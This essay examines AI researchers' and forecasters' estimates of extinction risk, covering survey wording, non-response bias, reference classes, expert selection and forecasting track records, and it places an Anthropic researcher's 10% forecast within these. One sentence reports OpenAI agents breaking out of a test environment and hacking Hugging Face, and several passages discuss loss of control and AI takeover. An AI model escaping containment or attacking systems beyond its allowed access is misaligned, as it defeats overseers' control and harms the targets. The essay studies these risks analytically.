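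Answers also depended on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled forecast could answer either version from the same beliefs, but the first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. A researcher who gave HLMI an even chance by 2050 would have been about ten years later than the first group and seven years earlier than the second. Compared with the forecast for full automation, the same researcher would have looked like an extreme outlier, 66 years earlier than the field.

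Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If that pace continued, the rest would take a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. This is weak evidence, since progress can speed up or stall, but it suggests that the earlier date fits better with what researchers had seen in their own work.

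Combining researchers' answers can also produce a forecast that matches no one's opinion. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, giving that person's probability for every year, and then averaged the curves. If one researcher in ten were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2027 and the other nine were certain that it wouldn't, the averaged curve would give a 10% chance by 2027, which none of them believed. The published forecast did give HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether most researchers gave it some chance or a few gave it a large one.

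Averaging respondents' probability curves handles answers of "never" fairly well. AI Impacts entered "never" as 100 million years, so people who gave that answer add almost no probability to the next few centuries but still count in the average. Averaging the dates instead would have given a result in the millions of years.

### Four ways to ask about extinction

AI Impacts used four wordings to ask about outcomes as bad as extinction. Nearly everyone received the first, which asked them to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives the medians and means from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress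 in AI* (2023) and Grace and colleagues' figures for the share of respondents who gave at least 10%.

| Event | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

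A researcher who answers 10% is at the median on the question about control but at twice the median on the question that assumes HLMI.

The question about control oddly got the highest median, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more probable than all of them together. The medians exaggerate the inconsistency, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half the group answers 10% or more. The share who did so was 47% in the group asked about AI advances in general and 51% in the group asked about control, a difference that could be chance in samples of 1,321 and 661.

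On the second wording, the mean is more than three times the median, so a person who says 16% looks average by the mean but rather worried by the median. The question with five outcomes has a much lower mean, 9%. One would expect it to be higher, since that question assumes HLMI exists and doesn't limit "extremely bad" to extinction or disempowerment. Respondents also had to divide their probability among four other outcomes, which may have lowered the high answers.

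The direct questions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. A researcher who gives extinction a 1% chance and permanent disempowerment 4% would answer 5%, and a newspaper might then report that as a 5% chance of extinction. AI Impacts lists this among the survey's real weaknesses, and notes that some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments. The XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% was for extinction alone, by 2100, so it isn't directly comparable with any figure in the table.

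### Whether worried researchers were more likely to respond

When AI Impacts published its survey results in January 2024, newspapers reduced them to a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Critics responded that the survey overstated the danger, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some suspect that researchers who worry about extinction were more willing to take part. Others object to the questions. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk. They complain that it treated researchers as people with privileged knowledge of the future and did not let them describe the risks in their own terms.

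AI Impacts has a good deal of evidence on participation. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The opening page of its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) likewise described the survey as a study of progress and asked for best guesses. About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything, but they could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. In 2022 AI Impacts also tried invitations with different logos, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its warnings about AI. Response rates hardly varied, though Grace admits that this wasn't a careful experiment.

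A more direct test excludes everyone with much interest in the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in a few conversations at most, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%. So activists taking the survey in large numbers can't have produced that figure.

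A milder bias among ordinary researchers is harder to rule out. In the survey, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If only half of all the researchers on the list would have done so, response rates of about 17% among that half and 13% among the other half would produce the published result. Response rates did differ by that much between other groups. Women responded at 66% of the average rate, and authors with more than 1,000 citations at 69%.

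Only a far larger bias could make an unconcerned field look concerned. If only one researcher in ten would have given at least 5%, about 87% of that group must have responded, compared with only 7% of everyone else. Non-response could plausibly have raised the median from 3% or 4% to 5%, but it is very unlikely to account for most of the concern in the survey.

The groups that responded less often didn't all differ from other respondents in the same way. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the average rate, and they expected HLMI sooner and gave higher estimates of risk. Highly cited authors held much the same views as everyone else. Time in the field made more difference than AI Impacts' summary suggests. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome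 at least a 5% chance was 58% among all respondents and 48% among those with 20 years or more in their field.

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked authors from two of the same conferences about the same five outcomes, which provides a partial outside check on the AI Impacts surveys. About 20% of the people they invited took part. The median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%, as Grace and colleagues report, while AI Impacts got 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Two surveys of similar people can evidently differ by that much, so a researcher who gives 2% should not count as unusual based on either survey.

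People who quit a survey partway through can also skew its results. In AI Impacts' survey, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least concerned, the true median would still be 5%, because that is also the answer at about the 47th percentile of the current results.

The same reasoning is much less reassuring for the XPT, where 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. In the worst case, the superforecasters' true median would lie at the 38th or the 62nd percentile of those who stayed. The remaining answers put no limit on the experts' true median, because more than half the experts left. If everyone who left was less worried than everyone who stayed, the true median would be lower than any remaining answer. Such an extreme split is unlikely, and many experts must have quit because they were busy. But the tournament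 demanded months of work on existential risk, so experts who thought the subject overblown had an extra reason to quit. That could have widened the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. It would be more informative than these worst cases to compare the first-stage forecasts of the people who later quit with those of the people who stayed.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Some respondents may also say 5% when they mean something much smaller. A person who thinks the risk is one in a million may not bother to type 0.0001% into a box where most people enter whole numbers.

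For example, FRI asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways and published the results in its 2023 report on the XPT. One group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. A millionfold drop would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

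A format effect that large can reverse who looks like the outlier. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, is 500 times below a median of 5%, but would look like an alarmist in a group whose median is 1 in 20 million, because their estimate is 2,000 times higher. The gap between the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts on extinction is much smaller, a factor of eight.

It isn't clear which format is closer to what people believe. FRI gave the examples and the new format to the same group, so their effects can't be separated. A list of freak accidents may lead people to assume the right answer is similarly small, just as a percentage box may make them think of numbers between 1 and 100. The respondents probably had no particular small number in mind before FRI asked.

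AI Impacts doubts that the same effect occurred in its survey. A researcher who put the risk at one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would have no obvious reason to type 5 instead of 0 or 1. Many others answered 10% or more, and probably not all of them were trying to express a tiny fraction. People who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had probably met other examples of rare events, gave answers that were similar to or slightly higher than those of people who hadn't. As far as Grace knew, the effect had also been seen only once, among people with less mathematical training than AI researchers.

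These are good reasons to believe that the median answer doesn't misstate a belief closer to one in a million, but they don't show that the lowest answers can be taken literally. Grace herself says she wouldn't be surprised if many of the answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. That would hardly affect the median or the mean, but it would matter a lot when using log-odds to decide which low answers are outliers.

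### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed AI researchers without asking for probabilities. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI-related papers to the online repository arXiv since 2020, and they analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires. One question, which 3,718 people answered in their own words, was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, putting each answer in up to three. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for the effect on jobs.

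The size of the existential-risk group depends partly on how answers are categorized. A separate category, for worries about keeping AI aligned with human values and under human control, had 4.0% of answers. Smaller categories covered advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment. These four and the existential-risk category together make up at most 12% of answers, so most researchers named something else however the group is defined. Some of the answers in that 12% have little to do with extinction.

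This is compatible with a median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey. Every AI researcher could give extinction a 5% chance, be nearly certain that AI will spread misinformation, and worry more about the misinformation. AI Impacts would then report a median of 5%, and the UCL team would find nobody who named extinction.

AI Impacts' own results have the same pattern. It asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. An AI system that causes a catastrophe because it has the wrong goals ranked seventh. In the same survey, 55% of those asked said people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

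The title of the same team's UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, goes further than the data. A question about what worries people most can't show what they think of everything else, so the results miss researchers who rank extinction second. A researcher who names extinction first has unusual priorities for the field but may still think extinction about as likely as other AI researchers do.

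The UCL result raises doubt about how seriously researchers mean their 5%. Extinction would be so much worse than misinformation that, on most ways of weighing harms, a 5% chance of it should come first. Researchers may worry mainly about harms they already see, or many may give 5% when asked for a number and rarely think about it afterwards. Neither survey can settle this, because their respondents were different people. It would help to ask the same researchers both questions, and to ask those who gave 5% but named a concern other than extinction to explain their answers.

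The samples differ too. The UCL team also invited scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects, and it did not pay respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for the UCL survey, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts that survey's rate at 4%, counting only the responses that the UCL team analysed. Measured as completed questionnaires per address, the rates are about 5% for the UCL survey and 13% for the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Non-response is therefore at least as serious a problem for the UCL finding that few researchers put extinction first as it is for the AI Impacts median of 5%.

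*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of the 675 people asked said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Concern may have grown since 2023, but AI Impacts didn't offer stopping as an option or ask what anyone should do, and a change in who was invited could account for some of the difference. Researchers' opinions about pace also don't show how likely they think extinction is. Someone who gives extinction almost no chance may want a slowdown to protect jobs, and someone who puts it at 10% may still want faster progress in the hope that better AI will cure diseases.

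## Which community a person should be compared with

Even a perfect survey of AI researchers would not show whether they are the right people to compare someone with. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) considers a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within five years, which he says "in some circles is not an extreme position". The median expert in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gives a 0.3% chance to a much broader category of catastrophe by 2030.

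Everyone belongs to many groups. A safety researcher at an AI company is also a computer scientist, an employee with a stake in the industry, and perhaps a member of the effective altruism movement. Their forecast may be typical in one of these groups and extreme in another.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem and usually discuss it in connection with probability. An insurer who wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old man will live to 80 gets one figure from the records of all men his age, a lower one from smokers and a higher one from marathon runners. The man may belong to all three groups. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions faces some version of this problem. He separates it into two questions. The first is what the man's probability really is, and Hájek answers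 that probability is always relative to some condition, so there is no single figure to find. The second is which figure should guide the insurer's decision, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

The same division applies to outliers. Once someone names a group, ordinary statistics can show whether a forecaster is an outlier in it. The hard part is deciding which group's disagreement should make the forecaster, or anyone else, reconsider.

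The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. This works less well for opinions, because people often join groups because of the opinions they hold. A flat-earth society member's view is typical of the society, but that is no evidence about the shape of the earth. And a narrow enough class contains only the person being assessed, who can't be an outlier in it. It is better to choose a group because its members know something relevant to the question.

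### How an outsider can recognise an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a non-expert can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. In his strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. In a weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence, the arguments and what leading researchers make of them, even if most of the expert's own conclusions are wrong. Outsiders can currently check only for the weaker kind of expertise on AI catastrophe, because nobody knows what will happen over the rest of the century.

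Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that an outsider might use:

- the arguments that the rivals give, and how well they answer each other
- whether other experts agree with them
- what people who assess expertise think of them, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right

He thinks the past record may be the best of these. The others are also useful for judging opinions on AI, but each has limits. An outsider who can't judge a technical argument can still notice when one side keeps answering objections and the other never does, though a practised debater may look better informed than they are. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence of skill in machine learning, but no equivalent degree exists for estimating the chance of human extinction.

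Experts' interests can be easier to check. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Outsiders have more trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers competing for money and recognition may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and asking more people in the same field won't reveal this habit.

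Agreement among experts counts for less than it seems to if they copy each other. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' each believing it. Learning that both believe H multiplies the odds of H by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

The first fraction is the evidence from X alone. The second measures how much more likely Y is to agree with X when H is true than when H is false. If Y always repeats what X says, the second fraction is 1 and Y adds no evidence.

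For example, suppose H starts with a 20% chance of being true, and X is twice as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. X's opinion raises the chance to 33%. If Y reached the same view independently and is equally reliable, the chance rises to 50%. If Y just follows X, it stays at 33%, however many other followers agree. Y can still add evidence after hearing X's reasons by looking hard for flaws and finding none, because Y might have rejected a false claim that X accepted.

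People on each side of the AI debate accuse the other side of groupthink. To judge this, an outsider would need to know how far each side's members have examined the arguments for themselves. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that outsiders can find this out, because all scientists rely heavily on colleagues' work and only someone who knows the field can tell sensible reliance from conformity. He accepts Goldman's signs as good ones but thinks that people can use them well only if they already trust the right sources. Someone who already trusts AI safety researchers may see independent thinkers where a critic sees a clique, and they can't settle the disagreement by counting how many people hold each view.

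If Levy is right, an outsider has no neutral way to choose the one correct comparison group, but can still say what each group knows and compare a forecast with several of them.

### Who would be an expert on AI risk

An AI catastrophe would take several steps, and different people know about different ones. Someone would have to build a capable enough system, it would have to cause serious harm or escape control, and governments and companies would have to fail to contain it.

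The people who build AI systems have the best view of how fast the technology is moving, and some of them use models the public hasn't seen. Their view of its speed matters for risk as well as timelines, since LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe much more likely if progress was rapid. The main objection to using them as the comparison group is that people who know how to train a model don't necessarily know how institutions will respond to it. Levy uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts' confident judgments about controversies outside their field.

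Builders also have money and careers at stake, but it isn't obvious which way these push them. Playing down danger protects a product, but talk of enormous power can make it sound valuable. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story from September 2026, covers videos by current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The staff said their fears were sincere and not marketing, and that the laboratories celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. If so, staff are under pressure at work to keep quiet about their fears.

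AI safety researchers study how systems fail and how people might lose control of them. They have the strongest claim to Goldman's weaker kind of expertise, because they know the arguments about catastrophe, the standard replies and the relevant experiments. But most entered the field because they already thought the danger was serious, and their funding depends on other people thinking so. They also have to predict the behaviour of much more capable models from the failures of existing ones.

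Forecasters have a record of accuracy that the other candidates usually can't show, though mostly on short-term questions. They also have less of a professional stake in the answer. The main objection is that a forecaster who can't judge a technical argument has to decide which specialists to believe, much as Goldman's outsider does.

Economists and security specialists know about the world an AI system would have to act in. An economist can point to how slowly firms adopted earlier technologies, and a security specialist knows how attacks succeed and how defenders recover. Many AI researchers have never had to study either subject. The objection is that these specialists learn from past cases, none of which involved a machine more capable than the people trying to stop it. Someone who assumes AI will behave like electricity or computer viruses will reach a reassuring conclusion, but that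 assumption is part of the dispute.

None of these groups covers every step, so none is the natural standard for a forecast of catastrophe. When a forecast looks extreme to one group, the step most worth questioning is the one that group understands. For instance, if economists find someone's risk estimate far too high, it is worth asking how fast that person assumes companies will hand work over to AI.

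### Worried people enter the field and unworried people stay out

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in 2026, right after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. According to Gowers, his two reasons were that he was very worried about AI killing everyone and that he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Someone who thought the risk negligible would have had much less reason to switch fields.

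This kind of selection can produce a large gap between groups even if nobody changes their mind. Imagine 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 200 are worried about extinction and 800 are not. If 30% of the worried ones and 1% of the others go into AI safety, the safety field will have 68 people, 60 of them worried. That makes 88% of the safety field worried, compared with 15% of the 932 researchers who stayed. In this example, a survey of the two fields might wrongly suggest that studying safety makes people worried.

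Selection also hides the opinions of people who might have been good critics. A researcher who finds the case for catastrophe weak after an afternoon's reading will probably go back to other work and never acquire a specialist's knowledge, so safety researchers can dismiss them as uninformed. A safety researcher who comes to think the danger is small may leave, and then later surveys of the field won't include them.

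So safety researchers' high estimates are weaker evidence than the same estimates would be from people assigned to the subject at random. But other AI researchers' low estimates have a similar weakness, because many of those researchers have never examined the arguments closely. Gowers describes putting off reading about the subject for fear that it would force him to "face up to moral responsibilities". Some people may stay out of the field because they suspect the arguments are good.

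To separate selection from learning, researchers would need to know what people thought before they studied the subject. Kestin and Soares (2026) provide a little evidence of this kind in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026, where Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

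The audience's median estimate was already in the 40–60% range beforehand and rose to 60–80% afterwards. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. An hour with the arguments can evidently change newcomers' estimates, at least briefly, though some of them may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

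Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the subject gave roughly the same estimates as people who knew little. This is weak evidence that knowledge makes no difference, because everyone there had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and newcomers who do so are probably more worried than most newcomers. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates that used the same wording. The two surveys were about two years apart and only four of the 89 were undergraduates, but the audience clearly wasn't a cross-section of Harvard.

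### Four groups and four different questions

People might make a high forecast look normal by comparing it with estimates from groups such as the Harvard audience, leaders in AI safety, the forecasting group Samotsvety, or a panel of experts that MIT researchers assembled. Each group answered a different question.

| Group | Event | Period and conditions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 AI safety and existential-risk leaders, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25% |
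| 13 Samotsvety forecasters | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe of certain kinds | 25% |
| 272 experts on MIT's panel, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | By 2030, for each of 24 types of AI risk | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| 89 members of a Harvard audience, March 2026 | Extinction caused by AI, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No end date, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median in the 40–60% range |

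The safety leaders were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's future. The question they answered didn't mention AI, though AI probably accounts for most of their concern. It also counted permanent disempowerment, in which people might survive but lose control of their future. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely. The leaders' answers also varied widely, from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

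These 59 people are not a random sample even of safety researchers. The organisers chose whom to invite and published answers only from attendees who agreed to share them. One critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of current thinking on AI safety and existential risk. The critic also objected that the organisers had circulated memos arguing for particular priorities, which could have made the answers more alike. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

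The leaders' timelines show how much the choice of group matters. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, was 2033, and their latest was 2045. Someone who says 2045 would match the latest answer at the summit but be five years earlier than the median LEAP expert. The summit's definition includes manual jobs, while LEAP's covers only mainly non-physical work. That should make the summit's dates later, so it can't explain why they are earlier. LEAP also sets a limit on cost and requires a panel to agree that AGI exists, which could explain part of the gap.

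Samotsvety's 25% matches the safety leaders' median, but it is the chance of an AI takeover, which people could survive. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if AI takes over, the chance of human extinction within 300 years is about one in four. Combined with his estimate, a 25% chance of takeover by 2100 gives about a 6% chance of extinction from it. By this calculation, comparing Samotsvety's figure with a superforecaster's estimate of extinction would make the disagreement look about four times as large as it is.

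The MIT panel's figures are for much smaller disasters than LEAP's. LEAP's threshold is more than 800 million deaths, while the panel's is a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even if nobody dies. A person could therefore agree with the panel on all 24 risks and still give human extinction by 2030 almost no chance. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel included policy advisers and technologists as well as AI researchers, from 37 countries.

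The panel ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see their peers' reasoning and then revise their answers. This helps people catch mistakes, but it makes their final answers less independent. By Goldman's reasoning, agreement in the last round is stronger evidence if the experts tested each other's reasons than if they drifted towards the majority.

IDM also mentions an earlier tournament's estimate of about 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. That was the AI experts' median in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and it was about eight times the superforecasters' median. A reader who sees only the 3% won't know that someone has already chosen the experts as the comparison group.

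### Evan Hubinger's forecast

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes a BBC report on the post. Hubinger called the risk from existing models low, but worried that AI might soon improve itself enough to threaten humanity. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. The natural reading of Hubinger's estimate is a chance above 10% that AI does kill everyone by about September 2036, though the word "could" is slightly ambiguous.

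Hubinger's estimate can be compared with LEAP's, even though the questions differ. The median LEAP expert gave a 2% chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. AI killing everyone by 2036 would also count as a "yes" on LEAP's question, so to be consistent, Hubinger must give "yes" a probability above 10%. That is at least five times the LEAP median, and the ratio may be larger because he might also expect catastrophes that leave survivors or come after 2036.

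Faster expected progress explains only some of the difference. When LEAP's experts assumed rapid progress by 2030, their median for 2050 rose to 5%, which is still less than half of Hubinger's minimum. They also answered in May and June, before OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Some of the experts may have become more worried since then.

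This puts Hubinger well above the median, but he is an outlier among LEAP's experts only if few of them gave answers as high as his, and the median doesn't show how many did.

His position among the safety leaders is less certain. Extinction by 2036 would also count as extinction before 2100, so his answer to their question must be above 10%. It could be 12%, which would be in the lowest quarter of their answers, or 60%, which would be in the highest. His post doesn't show whether he is typical or unusual in that group.

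Two other researchers published figures that sound similar. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in a video that Reuters described that there was at least a 10% chance AI could lead to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high". The Reuters report gives no date for this. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, says he isn't claiming precision. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome, but the deaths could come later.

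Irving estimates about a 50% chance of extinction at some point, and Hubinger and Nanda each estimate at least 10%. The three may still disagree about the next decade. Nanda, for example, could give extinction by 2036 a 2% chance without contradicting his stated view. The estimates do show that Hubinger isn't alone among well-informed people in taking extinction very seriously.

News coverage can blur these differences further. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) refers to a 10% chance within four years. A reader who took that for Hubinger's forecast would find it more than 30 times LEAP's 0.3% for 2030. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Losing control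 of AI is a different event from extinction, and "meaningful" could mean 2% or 30%.

### What the laboratories' staff think

Public statements can't show how common Hubinger's view is inside AI companies. A company with 2,000 researchers could easily produce three alarming statements in a month whether 40 or 1,600 of them put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Reporters have little reason to write about a researcher who puts it at 0.5%, and Palisade Research, the AI safety organisation that collected the videos, was looking for people with concerns to share. Other worried employees may keep quiet to protect their jobs, so the number of statements could make the view look either more or less common than it is.

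A petition has more names but the same problem. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI. The signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

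The statement contains no probability of extinction, so people who put the risk at 1% and at 50% could both sign it, the former because the tools would be a modest precaution and the latter as a first step towards a halt. The signatories' comments vary accordingly. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes about a "deadly race" and what people must do to survive, while Christian Ryan of Anthropic is concerned about the liberties of the free world.

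The views of people who didn't sign are even harder to infer. Some may think the danger is exaggerated, but others may never have seen the statement, may not trust the US government with the task, or may want something stronger. The share who signed also depends on which employees are counted. The 1,386 names would be 28% of 5,000 research staff but under 3% of 50,000 employees of all kinds.

A useful survey would invite a random sample from a list of everyone in a defined group, such as all technical staff at the leading companies. It would have to be anonymous, with someone other than the employers holding the answers. The questions should specify an event and a date, preferably in LEAP's wording, and the organisers should publish the whole distribution as well as the median. They should also record each person's team, because a company's safety researchers may differ from its other engineers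 for the same reasons that the two fields differ elsewhere.

LEAP surveyed some staff of leading AI laboratories, who made up about 8% of the 339 experts in its first three waves, or roughly 27 people. Even if those 27 were a random sample, a finding that half of them put the risk above 10% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. With a random sample of 400, the margin would be about five points, small enough to tell whether Hubinger's forecast is rare or common among his peers.

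## What past accuracy shows about each side

Even a perfect survey of laboratory staff would show only how unusual Hubinger's forecast is among his colleagues, not whether it is too high. Goldman thought an outsider's best evidence for that might be how people's past claims had turned out. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but since 2025, enough short-run questions about AI have resolved to compare superforecasters with experts, and people who expected rapid progress with people who didn't.

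### How a resolved question favours one side

The researchers who first identified superforecasters ranked people by the Brier score, as Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann note in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Lower scores are better, and the formula gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes that an event has probability q but states p, the score they should expect is

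2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

Only the first part depends on the probability they state, and it is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes the probability is 20% should expect a score of 0.32 if they say 20% and 0.34 if they say 10%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

A likelihood ratio compares two forecasters by dividing the probability one gave to what happened by the probability the other gave. Suppose Ann gives an event 60% and Ben gives it 20%. If it happens, the ratio favours Ann by 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the ratio favours Ben by 2 to 1, because he gave that outcome 80% and Ann gave it 40%. Under Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies the odds that Ann is the better guide by this ratio. An observer who started at even odds would be 75% confident in Ann after the event happened.

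The two measures can differ a lot for unlikely events. If Ann gave an event a 1% chance, Ben gave it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 1.96 and 2.00, almost equally bad, but the likelihood ratio favours Ann by 100 to 1. If it doesn't happen, both scores are nearly perfect and the likelihood ratio favours Ben by only 1.01 to 1. We therefore learn very little from a question about an unlikely event unless the event happens.

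### The tournament's first results

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 of 172 XPT questions that had resolved. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

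Yet the typical participant was no more accurate than two very simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly, so forecasts of little or no change tended to be accurate. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

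Superforecasters and experts had similar overall scores, but the experts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both climate technology and AI, so a general tendency to expect rapid change could explain part of their better record on AI, although the climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people.

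FRI also tested whether participants' short-run accuracy was correlated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had clustered around low or high estimates, that would have been some reason to prefer those estimates.

A weak link between skill and risk estimates could still exist, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck. A true correlation of 0.3 would then shrink to 0.15 in the data, and a study of 160 people would miss a correlation that small about half the time. The scores also combine questions on AI with questions on hydrogen and bioweapons, so they may be a poor measure of anyone's judgement of AI.

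### Four surprises about AI

Both groups underestimated how well AI systems would do on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They were even more surprised when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had expected this to happen in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight*. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to these outcomes, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them, with the likelihood ratios.

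| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
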